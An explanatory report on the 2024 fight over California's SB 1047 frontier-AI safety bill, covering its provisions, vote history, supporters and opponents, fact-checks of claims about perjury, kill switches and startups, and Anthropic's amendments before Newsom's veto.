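# The fight over California's SB 1047 and the online argument about AI

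## What did SB 1047 propose, and who took sides?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies building the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

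SB 1047 drew unusual attention abroad for a state bill. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reported the veto for the European Audiovisual Observatory, and Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, called SB 1047 the state's most-watched AI bill. It drew this attention mostly because many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, and the bill would also have bound companies elsewhere if they did business there. Congress had passed no comparable law, and California had acted before Congress on consumer privacy and net neutrality. The bill would have worked much like a national law for the handful of companies it covered.

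### What the bill would have required

Nearly every duty in the bill depended on whether a company had built a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOPs) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if this used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

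According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing that June, the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computation in the main threshold, so Wiener was legislating for models that nobody had yet released. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation threshold as the technology changed, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation or a new law.

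The bill dealt with catastrophes, which it called "critical harm". The term covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, even if a model had supplied it. The definition did not include discrimination or deepfakes, which are the subject of much other AI legislation.

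Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, the bill's central requirement, would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail that an outsider could check whether it had kept to the plan. Each developer would have set its own tests rather than using ones written by the state, but it would have had to publish a redacted copy of its protocol and follow it.

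Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it had to give the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The shutdown duty covered only training and copies the developer controlled. Earlier wording had left this limit unclear, and open-source developers fought over it.

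Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation if they warned the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, and extended the same protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. This protection went further than the rest of the bill because a worker at a covered developer could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one below the thresholds. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

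Under California's existing negligence law, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early version of the bill, people are liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. A developer whose model helped somebody commit mass murder could therefore have been sued even without SB 1047. The bill added duties that applied before anything had gone wrong, and the attorney general would have enforced them. The final text reserved its main penalties for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, that comes to about $10 million and then $30 million.

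The bill's last major provision was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups that could not afford their own. Wiener presented it as the part of the bill that would help the industry grow. The final text provided only for a consortium to draft a framework for the cluster, if the legislature later funded the work.

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) prints the official digests of the bill's successive versions, which show what changed. The covered-model test, the protocol, the shutdown duty, the attorney general's role, the whistleblower rules and the plan for a public cluster all remained in some form through the summer. Until June, the bill offered only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The June amendments made audits compulsory from 2028, and the August amendments moved the date up to 2026. The August amendments also removed the Frontier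 Model Division, the state regulator in earlier drafts, and left a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations.

### The calendar

Wiener had proposed an outline in September 2023 in SB 294, a bill of intent. The later dates and votes come from the official action history, which the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy copies under the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

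| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| June 5 and 20 | Amendments in the Assembly, the second set after the privacy committee's hearing |
| August 15 | The appropriations committee approves it with major amendments, 11–3 |
| August 19 and 22 | The amended texts appear |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
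| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |

Some sources give other totals for the final votes, including 49–15 and 29–9, and an early Assembly count of 41–9. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the members by name, 48 for and 16 against, which settles the Assembly figure.

One state senator voted against SB 1047 in May, and nine did in August, after amendments meant to meet the industry's objections. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico newsletter published between the two votes, in June, reports that tech companies wary of regulation had targeted the bill since February, but that it passed the Senate without major resistance and opponents stepped up the pressure once it reached the Assembly.

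### Who supported it, and why

Three organizations sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it from outside the legislature. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It argued in a letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that without a clear framework, an accident or attack could endanger Californians and derail the technology's benefits. Encode Justice, a youth movement, stressed that models of the size the bill covered did not yet publicly exist but would soon. The third sponsor was Economic Security California Action, whose parent organization later commissioned a YouGov poll on the bill.

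Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, supported the bill and gave it scientific credibility. Both had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The committee's staff cited that statement as a reason to act. But signers did not all take the same side on the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also signed the statement, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

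On September 9, with the bill on Newsom's desk, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter in support, some of them contradicting their employers. An open letter by AI company employees in June had dealt with whistleblowing in general, but its argument that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" is closely relevant to the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also wrote to Newsom in support, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed their own statement. The union had won limits on digital replicas of performers in its 2023 strike and had then pushed for state laws on them.

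The bill's supporters also had interests of their own. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety took money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, and that the center's head, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. The June register of supporters includes many small AI safety groups, several of them student or training programs. These connections partly support the idea that a single network was behind the bill, but the register also lists the California council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation, which don't fit that explanation well.

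### Who opposed it, and why

Trade associations made up most of the registered opposition. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the bill's requirements were vague and in places technically infeasible, and that developers would be liable for misuse they could not foresee. It argued that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. By late August, the Chamber had given up on amendments. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asked for a national approach instead.

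The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) reports an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave if the bill became law. Nobody can check this forecast because the bill was vetoed. The Chamber opposed the bill and published the forecast in a press release a week before the Assembly vote, which is reason enough to treat it as advocacy.

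Startup investors made a different case. In June, Y Combinator, which funds and trains young companies, circulated a letter from startup founders. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and said it had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". About half of the companies Y Combinator supports worked on AI, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, but hardly any young company could have spent $100 million on training a model. Any harm to them would have been indirect, most likely through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and change them. If fear of liability led Meta to stop publishing its Llama models, startups that built on Llama would lose the models their products relied on. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that the bill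 would kill open-source AI.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was the bill's loudest opponent. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describes the firm as an investor in many AI startups and lists Google and Meta as critics too. OpenAI joined them in August, arguing that the bill would hurt innovation and that the federal government should make such rules.

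The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI developers at the expense of newcomers. A LessWrong forum post, *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, asked whether people who had predicted a permanent monopoly for OpenAI would take it back now that OpenAI opposed the bill. The question is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a company can oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its smaller rivals more.

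Some academic critics also wanted a different kind of AI regulation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed the bill, as did Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur who favored targeted measures such as action against deepfake pornography and watermarks on generated material. Ng's position is close to the Chamber's complaint that the bill regulated technology instead of its uses. Which of the two to regulate was probably the most serious disagreement of the whole fight. Regulating uses makes sense if the danger lies in what people do with a model, but it would come too late if a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in almost anyone's hands or when it acts by itself.

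### The labels, and what polarization would look like

The online argument relied partly on labels. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement to do the most good with the resources available, and its donors fund much of the research on AI safety. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile word for people who think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible.

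Taking a position on SB 1047 did not by itself make someone an effective altruist (EA) or an effective accelerationist (e/acc). A union could want the bill signed without being an EA organization, and a venture capital firm with AI startups in its portfolio had a financial reason to oppose the bill whatever it thought of accelerationism. The label e/acc belongs only to people who used it for themselves. Still, people did infer positions from affiliations. When somebody posted a list of EA-linked organizations behind the bill, Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things", without addressing any of the bill's provisions, Fortune reported. The magazine's headline compared the two sides to the Sharks and the Jets, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

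Polarization here means that people sort themselves into two camps that distrust each other, and this is different from disagreement. Ng and Bengio could always hold opposite views of SB 1047 without the debate being polarized, as long as each took the other's reasons seriously and their allies felt free to agree with the other side on particular points.

The case allows two tests of this. One is whether participants split into hostile camps, dismissing claims because of who made them, and whether conditional or mixed positions became rare. The June register gives a first, limited answer. Of the 62 organizations on it, 39 supported the bill and 19 opposed it outright. Only four took a conditional position, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that would have supported the bill with changes. The small number of conditional positions is limited evidence of such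 a split, because a register of letters encourages organizations to pick a side and doesn't record how they spoke about each other on X.

The other test is whether people outside the camps lost the power to change the bill or the governor's decision. The evidence on this is in the bill's successive drafts and Newsom's reasons for the veto. Hostility on X does not settle the question, because legislators could have ignored it and negotiated with whoever brought them usable wording. Showing a loss would also require showing that moderates had more influence before the fight began, and a single bill offers little basis for that comparison.

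## Which claims about the bill spread on X, and were they accurate?

SB 1047 attracted little attention in its first months. In the last days of April 2024, objections to it spread quickly on X and the newsletter site Substack. People were reacting to a claim that the legislature had "fast tracked" the bill. Others disputed this, and it seems to have been wrong, because the bill still faced months of votes. Mowshowitz (2024), a blogger who writes about AI, thought well of the bill but wanted some changes to it. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, he found helpful criticism among the objections, but also misreadings and alarmism that had little to do with the bill's text.

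An unsigned list from that week gives some idea of what people were posting. Its compiler searched X for "sb 1047" posts from April 28 to May 5 and sorted them under 11 complaints. The compiler counted 35 authors, though the 38 links lead to 34 accounts. Eleven posts, the largest group, complained that the bill would hurt open-source and small developers or hand control of the rules to big tech companies. Nine predicted that companies would leave California or that its economy would suffer. A few criticized the drafting, including one that claimed the bill conflicted with the federal Stored Communications Act, and a few accused the bill's supporters of cherry-picking evidence or arguing in bad faith. The list includes two a16z partners, Martin Casado, under the burden on developers, and Anjney Midha, under the harm to open source.

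The list can't show how common each complaint was. The compiler used one search term, covered eight days and collected only objections. They didn't record how many posts the search returned or how many people saw each post. None of the 11 headings mentions prison or a kill switch, though claims about both became some of the most disputed of the summer.

The accuracy of these claims can depend on their dates, because Wiener kept amending the bill while people argued about it. The April 16 text was current when the surge began, and five more versions followed by July 3. Wiener answered the two firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated August 2. In September, two days before the veto, the think tank Brookings published an outside commentary, *Misrepresentations of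 California’s AI safety bill* (2024). It covers only the opponents' errors, so the supporters' statements need a separate check.

### Prison for failing to foresee misuse

In the spring the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, circulated a call to action warning that the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have "police powers" and could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. This was false. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the division could not enforce anything, because enforcement was the attorney general's job.

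Y Combinator's letter made the narrower claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", because they would have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Both June texts did contain the perjury clause. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and Wiener replied that a wrong prediction about a model is not a lie. Under the June 5 text, a developer that made an honest mistake about one of the bill's exemptions still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until the developer met the other requirements.

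In August a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but objected to what company officers would have had to swear to, which included the size of the harms a model might cause and the chance that their own safeguards would fail. The firm argued that nobody can state these precisely, so officers would worry about leaving out some remote danger, and their lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of. The state would then learn very little from the certificates. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make Y Combinator's claim true. Brookings also rejected the jail claim and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is so hard to prove. It noted that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause.

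### Proving a model safe

According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, an article highly critical of a16z, the firm told people that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed hazards. A group of Caltech researchers called such a standard "virtually impossible" to meet, and it would have been. But the bill required only "reasonable assurance", and by June 5 its definitions stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings counts the claim as a misrepresentation.

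The mistake was slightly more understandable in April. The digest in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the April 16 text, describes a "limited duty exemption" for a developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That sounds closer to proof, and the developer had to decide whether it qualified before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 that would stop companies from training frontier models. It was exaggerating, because the exemption was optional and a developer could follow the safety rules instead. But the committee's staff agreed that the timing was confusing, and the June amendments deleted the exemption.

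The same committee staff found a harder problem that the posts on X mostly missed. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computation in the main threshold. Yet very little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. The staff noted that GPT-4's training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens (word fragments), while OpenAI described roughly 200,000 as enough to start changing a model's behavior. They doubted that any developer could vouch for every version of its model that others could make by fine-tuning it below the limit. Although the staff supported the bill, on this point they came close to the critics' view that it asked for the impossible.

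Wiener did not answer the proof claim directly. He described the duty as a safety evaluation plus basic precautions, and asked anyone who found the wording unclear to suggest something better. By August, Andreessen Horowitz was no longer writing about proof. It complained, correctly, that the bill defined reasonable assurance only by what it did not mean, which left developers to guess the rest.

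### The "kill switch" and open-weight models

Opponents used the term "kill switch" for the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. A company that has published a model's weights cannot turn off the copies on other people's computers, so a requirement to be able to shut down those copies would have made open-weight release illegal. Y Combinator warned in its letter of a "de facto ban" on open-source AI. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, had already written that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

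Whether the duty went that far depended on how the bill defined a full shutdown. The spring text defined it as stopping a model and its copies on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz took this to mean the developer's own computers, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention control. That is probably what Wiener intended, but "a person" could be anybody, including somebody who had downloaded the model. By June 5 the text referred to the original developer and to operators of computing clusters. Brookings wrote that the earlier versions had "unambiguously" required control by the developer, but the spring wording was ambiguous.

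The June 20 amendments introduced a new ambiguity in the definition of a full shutdown, which now meant stopping the training of a covered model, stopping "a covered model" itself, or stopping all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". Wiener told the two firms that this made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once the developer no longer controlled a model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so the duty extended to every covered model, whoever controlled it.

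a16z was right about the grammar. But the bill also counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was a derivative, and control did matter for derivatives. Wiener's reading fit the whole definition better, though the wording was not entirely clear. Brookings called the claim ambiguous and did not count it as a plain misrepresentation. The final text added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model", which settled the question in Wiener's favor.

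Another of a16z's objections was weaker. The firm argued that developers would have to build shutdown switches into every model, because they could not know before training whether the bill would cover it. A company about to spend $100 million on computing would surely know. The firm also feared that hackers would exploit the switches, but the committee's staff had explained that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware running the model instead of the model itself.

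The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm gave open-weight developers a better reason to worry than the kill switch did. Brookings noted that a user could strip the safeguards from the leading open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future model had dangerous abilities, a jury might well decide that publishing its weights was careless. Developers already faced some of this risk under existing negligence law, so the bill's additional effect is hard to estimate. The spring text also left the original developer responsible for a model no matter how much additional training someone else gave it, which Mowshowitz considered the bill's most serious flaw.

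### Startups and the cost of computation

Wiener wrote that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". This was close to true in practice, but no version exempted a company for being small, so a startup that trained a large enough model would have had the same duties as Google.

In April the bill covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or that was likely to perform about as well as a model trained on that scale in 2024. Startup founders were right that small companies could eventually exceed that threshold as computing got cheaper, though none of them was near it. By June 5 the bill had added a $100 million cost test, which removed most of the problem.

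In August a16z still argued that the bill covered startups, but some of its reasons were weak. It wrote that early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had *raised* that much, and the bill counted the cost of training a single model. It also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be covered. The bill's text at the time, as amended on July 3, defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computation to pass the threshold, so an app company making small changes to someone else's model was not a developer. Brookings also pointed out this error.

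The firm then counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. It had confused the two thresholds. The lower one applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no publicly released model had reached 10^26, so there was not yet a covered model to fine-tune.

On one point a16z was right. The fine-tuning threshold had no dollar figure attached, and Wiener's repeated statement that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million left this out. (Elsewhere in the same letter Wiener did mention developers who used "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning.)

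As a rough illustration, if one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million. Hardly any startup could have paid for either in 2024. But if computing became ten times cheaper, the same fine-tuning would cost about $4 million and still bring a company under the bill, while a newly trained model would be covered only if it cost more than $100 million.

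From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could also have changed the fine-tuning threshold by regulation, again with no minimum cost. The bill would have required it to target the models that posed the greatest risk, so a16z was wrong to write that the bill put no limits on the division's discretion. But the committee's staff had already suggested that small amounts of fine-tuning might make a safe model unsafe, and a regulator who agreed could have lowered the threshold substantially. The Legislature added the $10 million minimum to the bill's final text in August.

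### What supporters got wrong

Wiener demanded accuracy in his letter but made errors of his own, the most important about lawsuits. He told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the text in print on July 1, a developer that broke the rules could be fined even if nobody was hurt. Harm or an imminent threat was required only for stronger remedies, such as an order to delete the model. Anthropic, which wanted this changed, correctly wrote in a letter that month that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm" had occurred. Brookings also wrote that suits over poor safety practice alone were possible until the August amendments.

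This error matters more than most, because a founder who relied on Wiener's letter would have thought the bill much weaker than it was.

Wiener also wrote that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, so companies would gain nothing by leaving. Y Combinator had claimed that companies outside the state would be free of the burden. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text didn't require a developer to do business in California or deal with the state in any way, and the July 3 definition of a developer indeed had no such requirement. Wiener may still have been right about how courts would apply the law, since a state has limited power over companies with no connection to it, but he presented a likely interpretation as if it were in the text. The firm's own arguments were also hard to reconcile, since it said both that the bill would burden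 commerce across the country and that developers could escape it by moving out of California.

Several claims contained smaller errors. Wiener wrote that "frontier model" was not a term used in the bill, although the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division. Mowshowitz denied that the bill would set up a new regulatory agency, since the division would sit inside an existing department. That understated the division's role, because the spring text required developers to implement guidance that the division would write. Lovely criticized a16z for warning of "civil and in some cases criminal liability" without adding that this applied only to people who lied to the government, but that limit applied only to criminal liability.

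### How the shutdown claim traveled

Lovely argues that a16z started misleading claims that more reputable people repeated until politicians treated the claims as fact. The shutdown claim is the main example. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". When Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, came out against the bill, she approvingly cited Li and a letter to Newsom from several House Democrats. OpenAI then cited the opposition of Pelosi and the other representatives in its own letter.

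Lovely documents the later steps, in which one opponent cited another by name. The first step, from a16z to Li, is an inference. Li made the same claim as a16z and did not disclose in her article that the firm had invested in her new company. This is a good reason to suspect influence, but Li had worked in AI for decades and could have reached the same view after reading the bill's June wording.

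It is also unclear how far the shutdown claim spread. Lovely disputes a different claim, the House Democrats' statement that the bill would force companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The bill did require developers to implement such guidance until June 20, but after that they only had to consider it. The statement was therefore almost two months out of date when the representatives wrote to Newsom on August 15. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, acknowledging that new amendments had improved the bill but finding "substantial problems" in its basic design. OpenAI cited Pelosi's and the representatives' opposition to the bill, rather than their specific claims, as a reason for a veto.

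### Attacks on motive

Much of the argument was about people's motives. Opponents often alleged regulatory capture, meaning that large companies or their allies were shaping the rules to keep out competitors. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made this case against the spring clause on models that matched the performance of larger ones. He thought the clause was meant to deny smaller rivals a cost advantage. Mowshowitz answered that the bill was about what a model could do, and that the amount of computation was only a way to estimate this.

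Other opponents pointed to the Center for AI Safety's EA funding. They also objected that Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and might have gained customers from mandatory audits. Hendrycks gave up the stake that summer.

Wiener and a16z were more polite to each other in their letters. Wiener called the jail claim a "scare tactic" but praised both firms as respected and talented, and a16z denied being a fearmonger while calling Wiener's aim laudable. Lovely was much harsher, accusing the bill's opponents of choosing "their personal profits" over the truth. Lovely's evidence included a 2023 letter to President Biden in which a16z claimed that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casado later retracted the claim but still had it pinned to his X profile months afterward.

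That is fair evidence of carelessness and a reluctance to correct a useful mistake. Lying is harder to show, because the speaker has to know that the statement is false. Lovely also named Dean Ball as a critic who had argued in good faith, though Ball wrote that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models. So even Lovely accepted that someone could honestly get the bill badly wrong.

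## Did people outside the two camps change the bill?

The last major rewrite of SB 1047, in August 2024, followed a letter from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome because it was likely to train models the bill covered. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, also noted that the company had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon and belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. But Anthropic thought that catastrophic risks were real and that companies had too little incentive to prevent them, so it didn't fit comfortably in either camp.

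### Anthropic's offer

On July 23, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company declined to support the bill as written but promised to support it if the committee accepted all of Anthropic's amendments. If the committee accepted only some of them, Anthropic wrote, it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, meaning state action against a developer for poor safety practice before any harm has occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a state agency that had never built the kind of model it was regulating might well demand the wrong ones. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities.

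Anthropic wanted the bill to rely mostly on holding developers liable after a catastrophe. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider how good the protocol was when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

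Anthropic thought this would also suit honest skeptics, who could skip precautions against dangers they didn't believe in and accept the legal risk. The offer is strange if the danger is mass casualties, because other people would bear most of the risk and a company might not be able to pay for the damage.

### What Wiener accepted

Wiener announced his amendments on August 15, when the bill passed Wicks's committee. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended text. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* quotes much of that text clause by clause.

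| Provision | Anthropic's request | Amended bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the covered-model threshold | Division abolished, but the agency also issues safety guidance and binding rules for auditors, overseen by a nine-member board | Partly adopted |
| Pre-harm penalties | Allow state action only over protocol failures, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Main fines only for harm or an imminent threat; court orders still possible for other violations | Partly adopted |
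| Perjury | Remove it | Removed | Adopted |
| Fine-tuning threshold | $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Remove them | Kept | Refused |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours, as before | Refused |
| Whistleblower rules | Cover only direct employees, and only false statements about the protocol or failures to follow it | Contractors and wider safety concerns still covered, with less paperwork for contractors | Partly adopted |

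The gap between the two fine-tuning thresholds would have grown as models became more expensive. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million, ten times the bill's.

Wiener limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that lied about its protocol or never wrote one, even if no one had been harmed. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could ask a court to order that company to comply, but the main fines required harm or an imminent threat. Mowshowitz, who supported the amended bill, found this "rather scary" when the harm was a catastrophe. A first fine, about $10 million for the cheapest covered model, would also have been small compared with the damage from a critical harm, so most of the deterrence would have come from lawsuits for damages.

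Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In a statement quoted by TechRepublic, he added that they did not include everything the company had requested. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credits Anthropic with ending the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This overstates the change, since court orders remained available, but crediting Anthropic seems right. The new rule that courts should weigh the quality of a developer's protocol and the $10 million figure for fine-tuning also closely follow Anthropic's letter.

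Other people had wanted some of the same changes. Mowshowitz notes that Dean Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen had warned that a new regulator would look for things to regulate. Y Combinator and a16z had attacked the perjury clause. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does not mention Anthropic. Calvin presented the fine-tuning threshold as protection for open-source developers and said a rule on uniform computing prices was removed because startups and larger companies had complained. Anthropic had also asked for that rule's removal.

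Anthropic probably got more changes than other critics because it offered to back the bill on stated terms, which no other leading developer had done. Lovely called Anthropic's letter the closest thing the bill had to industry support.

### How each side took it

Many safety advocates were unhappy with Anthropic's July letter. Lovely quoted a Vox report that it was "a major disappointment to safety-focused groups", which had expected Anthropic to welcome oversight. A researcher at a top AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed" with Anthropic. Wiener, by contrast, liked the "bulk" of the letter's proposals but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely.

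The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter AI regulation, polled California voters on Anthropic's ideas in early August. AIPI's *Poll* reports that 69 percent wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm, while 17 percent agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only afterward. AIPI's director accused Anthropic of trying to water the bill down. But Anthropic's proposal allowed action before a catastrophe in some cases, and a question that mentioned them might have produced a closer result.

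The amendments did not satisfy academic opponents either. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance". He thought Wiener had appeased a couple of leading companies and done little for universities and open-source developers.

On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent Newsom the company's second letter. Anthropic called the amended bill "halfway" between the original and its own version, and said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies publish protocols and be honest about them, and thought the liability rules would push companies to study the risks of their models. It thought a company like itself could manage the compliance burden. It warned that serious misuse of AI might be one to three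 years away and doubted that Congress would act in time.

Anthropic still had several concerns. The Government Operations Agency could shape the mandatory audits, and Anthropic feared that auditors would end up enforcing the agency's supposedly optional guidance. The attorney general could still seek court orders over any part of the bill before harm occurred. Anthropic's letter also listed the cloud checks, the incident deadline and the whistleblower rules as unresolved.

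"Halfway" is a fair description of the seven items in the table. Mowshowitz put the share at 75 percent or more, weighting the requests by importance and counting smaller ones that the table leaves out. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill, though Fortune reported its position as part of the bill's late support from major names in AI. (It did endorse SB 53, Wiener's next AI bill, as KQED (2025) reported.)

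Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition to it, writing that they had "underrated" the problem of needless burdens "until very late in the process". He was partly right. The pricing rule, which had little to do with catastrophes, stayed in the bill until August. So did the perjury clause, which gave opponents one of their most effective talking points. Mowshowitz disagreed, blaming a well-funded campaign by people who would have fought almost any bill. The events of August somewhat support his view, because OpenAI and several House Democrats came out against the bill even as Wiener removed many of the burdens. Still, a bill with fewer needless burdens in February might have kept some undecided people from turning against it.

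Reactions on X to the second letter were harsher. One opponent called for a boycott of Anthropic in a post viewed more than 600,000 times, and Garry Tan of Y Combinator warned that Anthropic's customers would notice how "decelerationist" the company was. These reactions are good evidence of polarization as defined earlier, since the letter had stopped short of endorsing the bill and listed its faults at length. But Brian Chau of the Alliance for the Future, whose group had warned that the bill would jail people for "thoughtcrime", said the hostility made him uncomfortable and cautioned against purity spirals.

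### Critics who kept talking, and a reluctant supporter

Ball and Mowshowitz had been arguing about the bill since February. Mowshowitz accused Ball of reading it as though the state would enforce every word literally, and compared him to the boy who cried wolf. Ball (2024) replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, where he called Mowshowitz "consistently thoughtful and probing" and recommended his newsletter. Ball attributed their disagreement to a deeper one about whether AI threatens human existence, but set that aside to discuss the bill's text.

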